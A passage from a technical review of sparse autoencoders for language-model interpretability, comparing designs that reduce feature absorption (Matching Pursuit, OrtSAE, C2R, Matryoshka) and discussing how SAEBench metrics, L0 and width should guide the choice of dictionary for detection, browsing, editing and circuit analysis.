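If two latents could fire, this dictionary would count the parent twice and make errors. Tied weights should therefore help a TopK SAE only when it has enough slots, but absorption is worst at low L0, when slots are few. The toy experiments don't test this prediction or include a language model. The closest language-model evidence comes from a design that also uses its dictionary for encoding.

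### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse representations. The SAE compares the input with every direction in the dictionary and activates the latent that matches best. It then subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder for a set number of steps. It has no separate encoder, so the weights are in effect tied.

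The SAE is meant to pick the parent first and then find the child in what remains. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. This suits data in which parent and child directions are orthogonal but sibling directions may be similar.

Costa and colleagues compared SAE designs on a toy tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE avoided it but made siblings point partly away from each other, which they didn't do in the data. Only the Matching Pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, but it distorted both when the siblings were highly similar.

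*Tree SAE* found the opposite in a language model. Matching Pursuit SAEs trained on GPT-2 small showed considerably more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. Their latents were also harder to explain, increasingly so as L0 rose, even though they reconstructed the activations best of all the designs tested. The model's small size limits this evidence too, but *SynthSAEBench* found the same pattern on synthetic data, where Matching Pursuit SAEs had excellent reconstruction but poor latents.

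The two-latent dictionary from the tied example suggests why. The direction $f_1 + f_2$ matches the input best when both features occur, and $f_1$ matches best when the parent occurs alone. In both cases, subtracting the match leaves nothing, so the absorbed dictionary needs only one step, whereas separate latents need two when both features occur. Extra steps don't reveal the absorption through double counting, as extra slots would in a tied TopK SAE, because the encoder subtracts each match before the next step. The toy result shows that training can still find the true features, but the encoding procedure doesn't prevent absorption.

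Costa and colleagues say they intended the design as a tool for studying features that ordinary SAEs handle badly, not as a superior SAE. Most of their tests on trained networks use image models, where they measure reconstruction and dictionary structure instead of absorption.

### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

When a child's latent absorbs its parent, their decoder directions become more alike. In the $\delta$ family, the cosine similarity between them is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which rises from 0 without absorption to 0.71 with full absorption. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on this similarity to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step, the latents are randomly divided into blocks of about 8,000. The penalty is the average squared cosine similarity between each latent and the most similar other latent in its block. Working in blocks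 avoids comparing all 65,536 latents with one another.

The choice of directions to compare is important. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with top-level and low-level latents, in which a penalty pushes each latent's encoder direction to be at right angles to the other latents' decoder directions. In the $\delta$ family, this is already true at every degree of absorption:

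$$e_1 \cdot d_2 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

The product $e_2 \cdot d_1$ is also zero, so the penalty can't discourage this kind of absorption. Any protection would have to come from another part of the design, such as the requirement that the top-level latents reconstruct the input on their own, which resembles the Matryoshka loss.

Korznikov and colleagues trained OrtSAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at eight L0 values from 25 to 130. Throughout this range, absorption was lower than in BatchTopK SAEs and slightly higher than in Matryoshka SAEs. At an L0 of 70, it was 0.17, or 65%, lower than in BatchTopK SAEs, which implies values of about 0.09 for OrtSAE and 0.26 for BatchTopK. However, an experiment with different block sizes at the same L0 gave OrtSAE values of 0.15 to 0.20, so the size of the reduction is less certain than the 65% figure suggests.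 Explanation scores were similar for all three designs at every L0.

They also tested layer 20 of two language models, at an L0 of 70 only:

| | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Variance explained, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% | 0.070 | 76.2% |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% | 0.022 | 72.2% |

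OrtSAE removes more than half of BatchTopK's absorption and explains only 0.7 percentage points less variance. Matryoshka removes at least 85% but explains three to five points less. The choice between them depends on how much absorption a user can accept.

The penalty may have a drawback that these scores don't measure. In an OrtSAE, the average latent is hardly more similar to its nearest neighbour than it would be in a dictionary of random directions. If a language model represents related concepts, such as the days of the week, with similar directions, the penalty will push their latents away from the true features. The toy tree of Costa and colleagues would be a good test because its siblings overlap by design.

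### A penalty across many inputs

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the similarity penalty with a batch penalty, which depends on how activation is distributed across latents over a batch of inputs. For each latent, the batch penalty takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared activations over the batch, whereas an L1 penalty adds up the activations on each input. The batch penalty is larger when a feature is spread over two latents.

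For example, take 25 inputs, of which 20 contain only the parent and five contain both features, all at strength 1. With decoder directions of length 1, full absorption lowers the L1 penalty, as before, but raises the batch measure, added over both latents:

$$\text{No absorption:}\quad \sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$$

$$\text{Full absorption:}\quad \sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$$

However, the batch measure is lowest, at about 7.07, when $\delta = 1/3$, so on its own it would favour moderate partial absorption over none. Jin and colleagues prove that the measure rises with absorption only above a turning point that depends on the strengths and frequencies of the two features. In the trained SAEs they checked, the typical turning point was at a $\delta$ of about 0.10, and 88% of the absorbed pairs were above their own turning point.

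The full C²R penalty multiplies the batch measure by the squared cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. In the example, this makes the penalty zero when there is no absorption, which removes the preference for a $\delta$ of 1/3. The cosine similarity term, which C²R shares with OrtSAE, is therefore essential. The batch measure mainly strengthens the penalty for latents that fire often or strongly.

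Jin and colleagues trained their own versions of the competing designs, so their study is an outside test of OrtSAE. The next table shows averages over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The prediction score compares the language model's output probabilities before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 1 if the probabilities are identical and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activation to zero.

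| | Absorption (95% interval) | Prediction score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 | 0.931 |

OrtSAE again had less than half as much absorption as BatchTopK, and the intervals are far apart. This is good confirmation of the original result, at least at one L0. OrtSAE had more dead latents than the other designs, but they were only 4.6% of the dictionary, which is too few to explain a difference this large.

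C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because their intervals overlap. A small real advantage is still likely, because C²R also had less absorption than OrtSAE in single runs on a later layer, on two 8-billion-parameter models, with different training text, and with twice as much text. Jin and colleagues describe C²R as having the lowest absorption on both of the larger models, but their own figures for Llama 3 8B are 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. C²R did have the lowest absorption on Qwen3-8B, though even BatchTopK's was below 0.01, so there was little to reduce.

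Jin and colleagues argue that C²R offers the best balance because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately, but their table shows a loss of only about 0.003 in the prediction score. C²R also can't match Matryoshka's absorption just by strengthening its penalty. Doubling the penalty cut absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952, well below Matryoshka's. Matryoshka SAEs also did best in the two tests that remove latents to isolate a concept, scoring 0.117 on SCR and 0.037 on TPP, compared with 0.105 and 0.023 for C²R.

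In the main comparison, C²R had less absorption than BatchTopK and OrtSAE across L0 values of 60, 80, 100 and 120. But that range spans only a factor of two and excludes values below 40, where Matryoshka SAEs are also least well tested. The five-run comparison at an L0 of 100 can't show whether absorption still rises as L0 falls. No outside group appears to have repeated the C²R results.

### Reusing latents from a less sparse dictionary

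Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the Matryoshka loss but start training with a small set of latents that were useful in earlier SAEs. They train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in its innermost level affects the language model's next-word predictions. To do this, they multiply the latent's activation by the gradient of the prediction loss along its decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect, freeze those latents' encoder directions, and train the rest of a new SAE from scratch.

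They repeated this seven times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 target of 320 for the latents outside the frozen set. The 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds became a fixed core for new SAEs. They needed the high L0 because SAEs with an L0 of 20 to 80 kept few of the same latents from one round to the next.

The method could reduce absorption in two ways. First, the frozen encoder directions come from SAEs with a high L0, where absorption is usually low, and they can't acquire the $-\delta f_2$ component that turns off a parent on its child's inputs. Second, the core latents in the main experiment don't count towards the limit on active latents, so turning one off doesn't free a slot for another, and absorbing it loses its usual benefit.

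Martin-Linares and Ling trained SAEs with this core at six L0 targets from 20 to 640 and compared them with the Matryoshka SAEs from SAEBench. Absorption and RAVEL scores improved, but explanation scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values, so the method loses one of the main benefits of a very sparse dictionary.

Because the core latents are exempt from the limit, these SAEs use more latents than their nominal L0. In a control experiment, the researchers applied the limit to the core as well and found similar overall trends, so the exemption can't fully explain the improvement. The absorption score tests only first-letter features, and it's unclear how many of the 197 core latents represent them. If few do, freezing the core must help the other latents indirectly.

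Finding the core takes seven full training runs, although each later SAE takes no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. The published comparison covers one layer of one language model, and no outside group appears to have repeated it.

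## Which metric should decide which dictionary to use?

No single score can decide which dictionary to use, because published scores consistently rank different SAEs best. It is better to rule out SAEs with high absorption or an impractically high L0, then choose among the rest with a test that resembles the intended use. For Gemma 2 2B, this usually leads to a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of about 80 to 160.

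### The case against an overall score

Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining SAEBench's eight scores into one. Users have different priorities, and the scores differ in scale and noise, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Even a plain average gives more weight to scores that vary more. Among the ten SAEs in the worked selection below, loss recovered varies by 0.031 and the absorption score by 0.267, so absorption would affect an average of the two more than eight times as much.

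Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing training methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, with baselines that differ only in the method. Many scores depend strongly on L0, so a method tested at a single value may look better only because its SAE is more or less sparse than the baseline. For general use, they call an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise and suggest a large Matryoshka SAE in that range.

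The results of Ghosh and colleagues show how evenly the scores divide. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at two widths, with an L0 of about 80 and about 160. That makes six pairs of SAEs that differ only in L0:

| Score | Better L0 | Pairs in which it was better |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 80 | 6 of 6 |
| 1-sparse probing | 80 | 6 of 6 |
| SCR | 80 | 5 of 6, with one tie |
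| Unlearning | 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Loss recovered | 160 | 6 of 6 |
| TPP | 160 | 6 of 6 |
| RAVEL | 160 | 6 of 6 |
| Absorption score | 160 | 5 of 6 |

Each L0 is better on four of the eight scores. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but their directions hardly vary, so more precise measurements would be unlikely to produce a single winner.

However, the compromise range doesn't narrow the choice much. In the same data, SAEs with an L0 between 50 and 150 have absorption scores from 0.007 to 0.518, because absorption also depends on architecture and width.

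*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports SAEBench results for three language models. It also reports that explanation scores are highest at low L0, while RAVEL scores improve at moderate L0. But it describes absorption in Gemma 2 2B as low in sparse SAEs, the opposite of what Karvonen and Ghosh and their colleagues found. One possible reason is that SAEBench inverts the absorption scale, so a low point means high absorption.

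### Does L0 have a correct value?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that each SAE has a correct L0, below which its latents mix correlated features. On their view, an L0 of 80 could be an error rather than a compromise. In the layers they tested, the elbow in decoder similarity and the best sparse probing results both pointed to an L0 of around 200.

The six pairs support this only in part. TPP and RAVEL scores are better at the L0 closer to 200, as expected if the latents there mix fewer features. But 1-sparse probing scores are better at an L0 of 80 in every pair, although only one of the six differences is clearly larger than the noise. The probing result fits the earlier caution that the best L0 for a 16-latent probe may not be the best for a single latent.

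The figure of 200 also comes from only three layers of two small language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using decoder similarity alongside other signals, including sparse probing where labelled data exist. They think the case for decoder similarity is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, which have no probing benchmark.

The approximate feature activation SAE selects its own L0. It assumes that the true features are as close to right angles to one another as possible, and it activates latents until their combined length is close to that of the input. Researchers don't have to set L0 directly, but another setting in the loss may affect it, and the resulting L0 is much higher than most researchers consider practical.

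Someone weighing both recommendations could choose an L0 of about 150, which is at the top of the compromise range and fairly close to the elbow. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 lowers the explanation score by 0.003 to 0.058 across the six pairs. It cuts absorption by more than half in all four flat pairs, but in the two Matryoshka pairs absorption changes by at most 0.015, rising in one and falling in the other. Reducing absorption is therefore a reason to raise L0 only in a flat SAE.

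### Is one level of detail right?

Leask and colleagues deny that SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of concepts that can't be divided further. Bussmann and colleagues summarise two findings from that work. When a dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts, while the rest covered concepts similar to the old ones more sparsely. Leask and colleagues also used meta-SAEs to show that many latents are combinations of more basic parts. If no size gives the right units, the choice has to depend on the task. For example, a study of punctuation in general needs a coarser dictionary than a study of commas.

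Other evidence suggests that the units aren't unique even at a single dictionary size. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the latents closely matched one in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different latents. A later study cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, which makes the disagreement less serious.

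Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grow, under certain conditions, including that all the best solutions have the same encoder and decoder directions. A strict hierarchy of features can violate this condition, because a BatchTopK SAE with enough slots for every feature can have the same loss at every degree of absorption. Two training runs could then end with different amounts of absorption, and more data wouldn't remove the difference.

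The argument against canonical units justifies some splitting, but not absorption. A latent for commas and a latent for punctuation are each useful at some level of detail. A latent for "words that start with S, except 'short'" isn't useful at any level, because no task would need that exception. Karvonen and colleagues call such latents "gerrymandered".

Bussmann and colleagues therefore give priority to keeping general concepts intact, even if reconstruction is somewhat worse. At an L0 of 40, they accept explaining two percentage points less variance to get about a tenth of the absorption. This is compatible with the view of Leask and colleagues, because a Matryoshka SAE contains dictionaries of several sizes that the user can choose among later. Bussmann and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit work that needs precise reconstruction. For most other purposes, the drop in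 reconstruction quality seems small. In the replication by Ghosh and colleagues, the SAEs with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 recover 0.985 of the loss with the Matryoshka design and 0.987 with BatchTopK.

### Description length

Another proposal is to choose the dictionary that compresses the activations best. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey suggested this in 2024 as MDL-SAEs (minimum description length SAEs). The description length is the number of bits needed to specify an activation vector using the dictionary, including which latents fire and how strongly.

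This rules out the infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, because naming one latent out of infinitely many would take infinitely many bits. Description length therefore puts a price on width as well as on the number of active latents. If all combinations of $k$ active latents from a dictionary of $h$ are equally likely, naming the combination takes

$$\log_2 \binom{h}{k}$$

bits. At a fixed $k$ that is small compared with $h$, quadrupling the width adds about two bits per active latent.

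*Sparse but Wrong* points out that the method can't select an L0 for a given width. The comparison requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, since otherwise an SAE could save bits by leaving information out. At a fixed width, changing L0 also changes reconstruction.

Even when two SAEs have nearly equal reconstruction, description length can favor the one with more absorption. Of the two BatchTopK SAEs compared earlier, the narrow one has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 160, and the wide one has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80. By the formula above, naming the active latents takes about 1,290 bits in the narrow SAE and 885 in the wide one. The wide SAE also has half as many activation strengths to record, so its description would be shorter, even though it has ten times the absorption. This calculation is rough because real latents fire at different rates and the dictionary itself also takes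 some bits to describe.

The toy example with a parent in 25% of inputs and a child in 5% suggests why this happens. If the code treats each latent separately, recording which latents fire takes 1.10 bits per input for the faithful pair and 1.01 for the fully absorbed pair. But a code that uses the hierarchy needs 0.99 bits for either pair, because both distinguish the same three cases: neither feature, the parent alone, or both. Whether description length rewards absorption therefore depends partly on the code. Karvonen and colleagues explored a description-length test for SAEBench, but the test isn't among the benchmark's eight scores.

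### Lowering absorption without improving the dictionary

A researcher who selected SAEs by absorption alone could get a better score in several ways that don't make the dictionary more useful. The table gives three examples from Ghosh and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Change | Absorption score | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the L0 of a ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents from 84 to 1,290 | 0.274 → 0.053 | Explanation score falls from 0.849 to 0.712 |
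| Shrink a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 from 65,000 to 16,000 latents | 0.250 → 0.093 | Fewer specific concepts have their own latent |
| Train a BatchTopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million | 0.250 → 0.101 | Explanation score falls from 0.831 to 0.785 |

Raising L0 is the easiest of these ways to improve the absorption score to abuse, and here it leaves latents whose descriptions predict almost nothing about when they activate. Shrinking the dictionary far enough causes feature hedging, which the absorption score doesn't detect. Dead latents and extra splitting can also improve the score, as described earlier.

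Some of these changes can be reasonable. A narrower dictionary may be best for someone who needs only general concepts. But the absorption score would be just as good if the change had removed latents the user needed.

The test also measures the coverage of only 26 to 78 latents, or one to three main latents for each of the 26 letters. That is at most about 0.1% of a dictionary of 65,536 latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. An SAE could have good latents for spelling and poor ones for legal language, medicine or deception.

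A limit on the absorption score is hard to interpret without the settings used to compute the score. The first version of SAEBench required an absorbing latent to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and to supply at least 40% of the concept's direction. The later version turned both thresholds off, so an absorption score of 0.05 from one version isn't equivalent to 0.05 from the other.

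### A worked selection

Suppose someone wants an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Ghosh and colleagues give these results for three architectures, with every SAE trained on 500 million tokens:

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Explanation score | Absorption score | 1-sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.712 | 0.053 | 0.805 |
| ReLU | 914 | 0.993 | 0.734 | 0.058 | 0.808 |
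| ReLU | 564 | 0.990 | 0.749 | 0.110 | 0.805 |
| ReLU | 271 | 0.984 | 0.785 | 0.209 | 0.796 |
| ReLU | 163 | 0.977 | 0.802 | 0.254 | 0.800 |
| ReLU | 84 | 0.964 | 0.849 | 0.274 | 0.806 |
| BatchTopK | 160 | 0.992 | 0.800 | 0.025 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 80 | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.093 | 0.765 |
| Matryoshka | 159 | 0.990 | 0.827 | 0.022 | 0.785 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 0.985 | 0.849 | 0.007 | 0.806 |

Of the SAEs, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 1,290 reconstructs the activations best. But choosing by reconstruction alone would favor principal component analysis over any SAE. This standard method, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a baseline, reconstructs the activations perfectly when it uses about as many components as the activation vector has dimensions. Reconstruction is informative only when comparing dictionaries with a similar L0, and BatchTopK reconstructs best at both 80 and 160.

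The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 84 and the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 80 tie for the best explanation score, but their absorption scores differ greatly. The ReLU SAE has an absorption score of 0.274, while the Matryoshka SAE's is 0.007, the lowest in the table.

The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 914 scores highest on 1-sparse probing, but its lead over most of the others is too small to be reliable. Only the two BatchTopK SAEs trail it by more than 0.035, the gap that Chanin found necessary. SAEBench later added a version of the test with 113 datasets, which should allow finer comparisons.

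Probing is more useful when combined with an absorption limit. With a limit of 0.05, three SAEs remain, and the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 80 has the best probing score. With a limit of 0.06, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 914 also qualifies and scores 0.002 higher, a difference far smaller than the noise. Also requiring an L0 of at most 200 excludes that ReLU SAE, and the same Matryoshka SAE then has the best probing score at any absorption limit from 0.007 to 0.25. At higher limits, its lead over the ReLU SAEs disappears or becomes negligible, but there is then little or no reason to set an absorption limit.

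The exact limit on the absorption score matters more when no Matryoshka SAE is available. Among the flat SAEs with an L0 of at most 200, a limit of 0.05 leaves only the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160, which has the worst probing score in the table. Raising the limit to 0.10 also allows the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80, whose probing score is 0.061 higher. There is no principled way to choose between these limits, since an absorption score of 0.10 doesn't mean that the latent misses 10% of its cases. A user would have to examine the latents that matter for the task.

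Adding wider dictionaries doesn't change the overall result, but it raises doubts about the suggestion to use a large Matryoshka SAE. At an L0 of 80, the Matryoshka SAE with 65,000 latents recovers slightly more of the loss than the one with 16,000 and does better on RAVEL (0.607 versus 0.560), but it does worse on explanation, absorption, probing, SCR and TPP. These results come from single training runs in one replication, so they don't outweigh the broader comparison in which Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs generally improve with width.

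### Choosing a test for the use

For a detector, the metrics that matter are recall and precision, and there is direct evidence that they suit this use. *SynthSAEBench* confirmed that a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, so a user for whom misses are worse than false alarms should prefer a higher L0 than the F1 score alone would suggest. Someone with labelled examples should measure both metrics on the latents they plan to use, and run an absorption test to see whether other latents explain the misses. They should also compare the latents with a linear probe, since probes beat every SAE on the synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench*, with an average precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968. For someone without labels, the sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues is the closest substitute for measuring recall.

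Explanation scores are the natural choice for browsing, in which a person reads through latents to see what a model might represent, because the reader wants labels that predict where latents fire. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that the language model's judgements correlate with those of people. This supports the score itself, but the idea that a higher score leads to better discoveries is still supported only by argument. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that the score may miss what researchers learn by examining latents by hand. Absorption is a sensible tie-breaker, as with the two SAEs that scored 0.849, because a reader who sees the label "starts with S" will probably assume that the latent covers "short" too.

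For editing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL have the advantage that they test actual changes to the latents. Different SAEs score best on these tests, so the choice of metric should depend on the kind of edit. SCR and TPP set latents to zero, which removes a concept only if the selected latents include all those that represent it. RAVEL changes the values of latents, which can work even when it affects only a few of those that represent the concept. SCR and TPP are therefore better metrics for removing a concept, and RAVEL for replacing one attribute with another.

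In Ghosh and colleagues' results, Matryoshka SAEs clearly lead on removal among SAEs with an L0 below 200. The best Matryoshka SAE scores 0.459 on SCR, while the best flat SAE, a BatchTopK, scores 0.354. On TPP, the best scores are 0.204 for Matryoshka and 0.108 for JumpReLU. On RAVEL, the best JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs are almost equal, at 0.630 and 0.624. Karvonen and colleagues report that a supervised method reaches 0.87 on RAVEL, so someone who knows which attribute to edit may not need an SAE.

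SCR and TPP can also rank dictionaries differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared TopK SAEs with designs meant to make the learned dictionary unique, using Pythia-160m. TopK did well on SCR, but one of the new designs had the best TPP score and the best reconstruction. The paper suggests that TopK may score well on SCR because a value of zero in a TopK SAE clearly means that a concept is absent. That explanation is untested, but it's a good reason to try the intended edit on each dictionary before choosing one.

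Steering adds a latent's direction to the activations, whereas SCR and TPP remove latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that latents from an SAE whose L0 is too low push the model towards combinations of features that never occur in its training data. They suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they don't test it.

For circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model interact to produce an output, the number of latents needed for each concept matters most. Bussmann and colleagues found that each first letter needed one latent in Matryoshka SAEs and three in BatchTopK SAEs. If two connected concepts each took three latents, a researcher might have to examine nine connections instead of one. Absorption also complicates the analysis. The path from "short" to its first letter runs through a different latent from the path for most other S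 words, so a circuit found with one word might not apply to another.

This match is supported mainly by argument. Karvonen and colleagues say that isolating a concept in a small group of latents is crucial for circuit analysis, but none of SAEBench's tests traces a circuit. Their closest evidence is that the ranking of architectures on SCR and TPP stays similar when they remove between 5 and 50 latents, but not when they remove 500. A direct test would take a known behaviour, such as naming a word's first letter, and count how many latents each SAE needs to reproduce it across many words.
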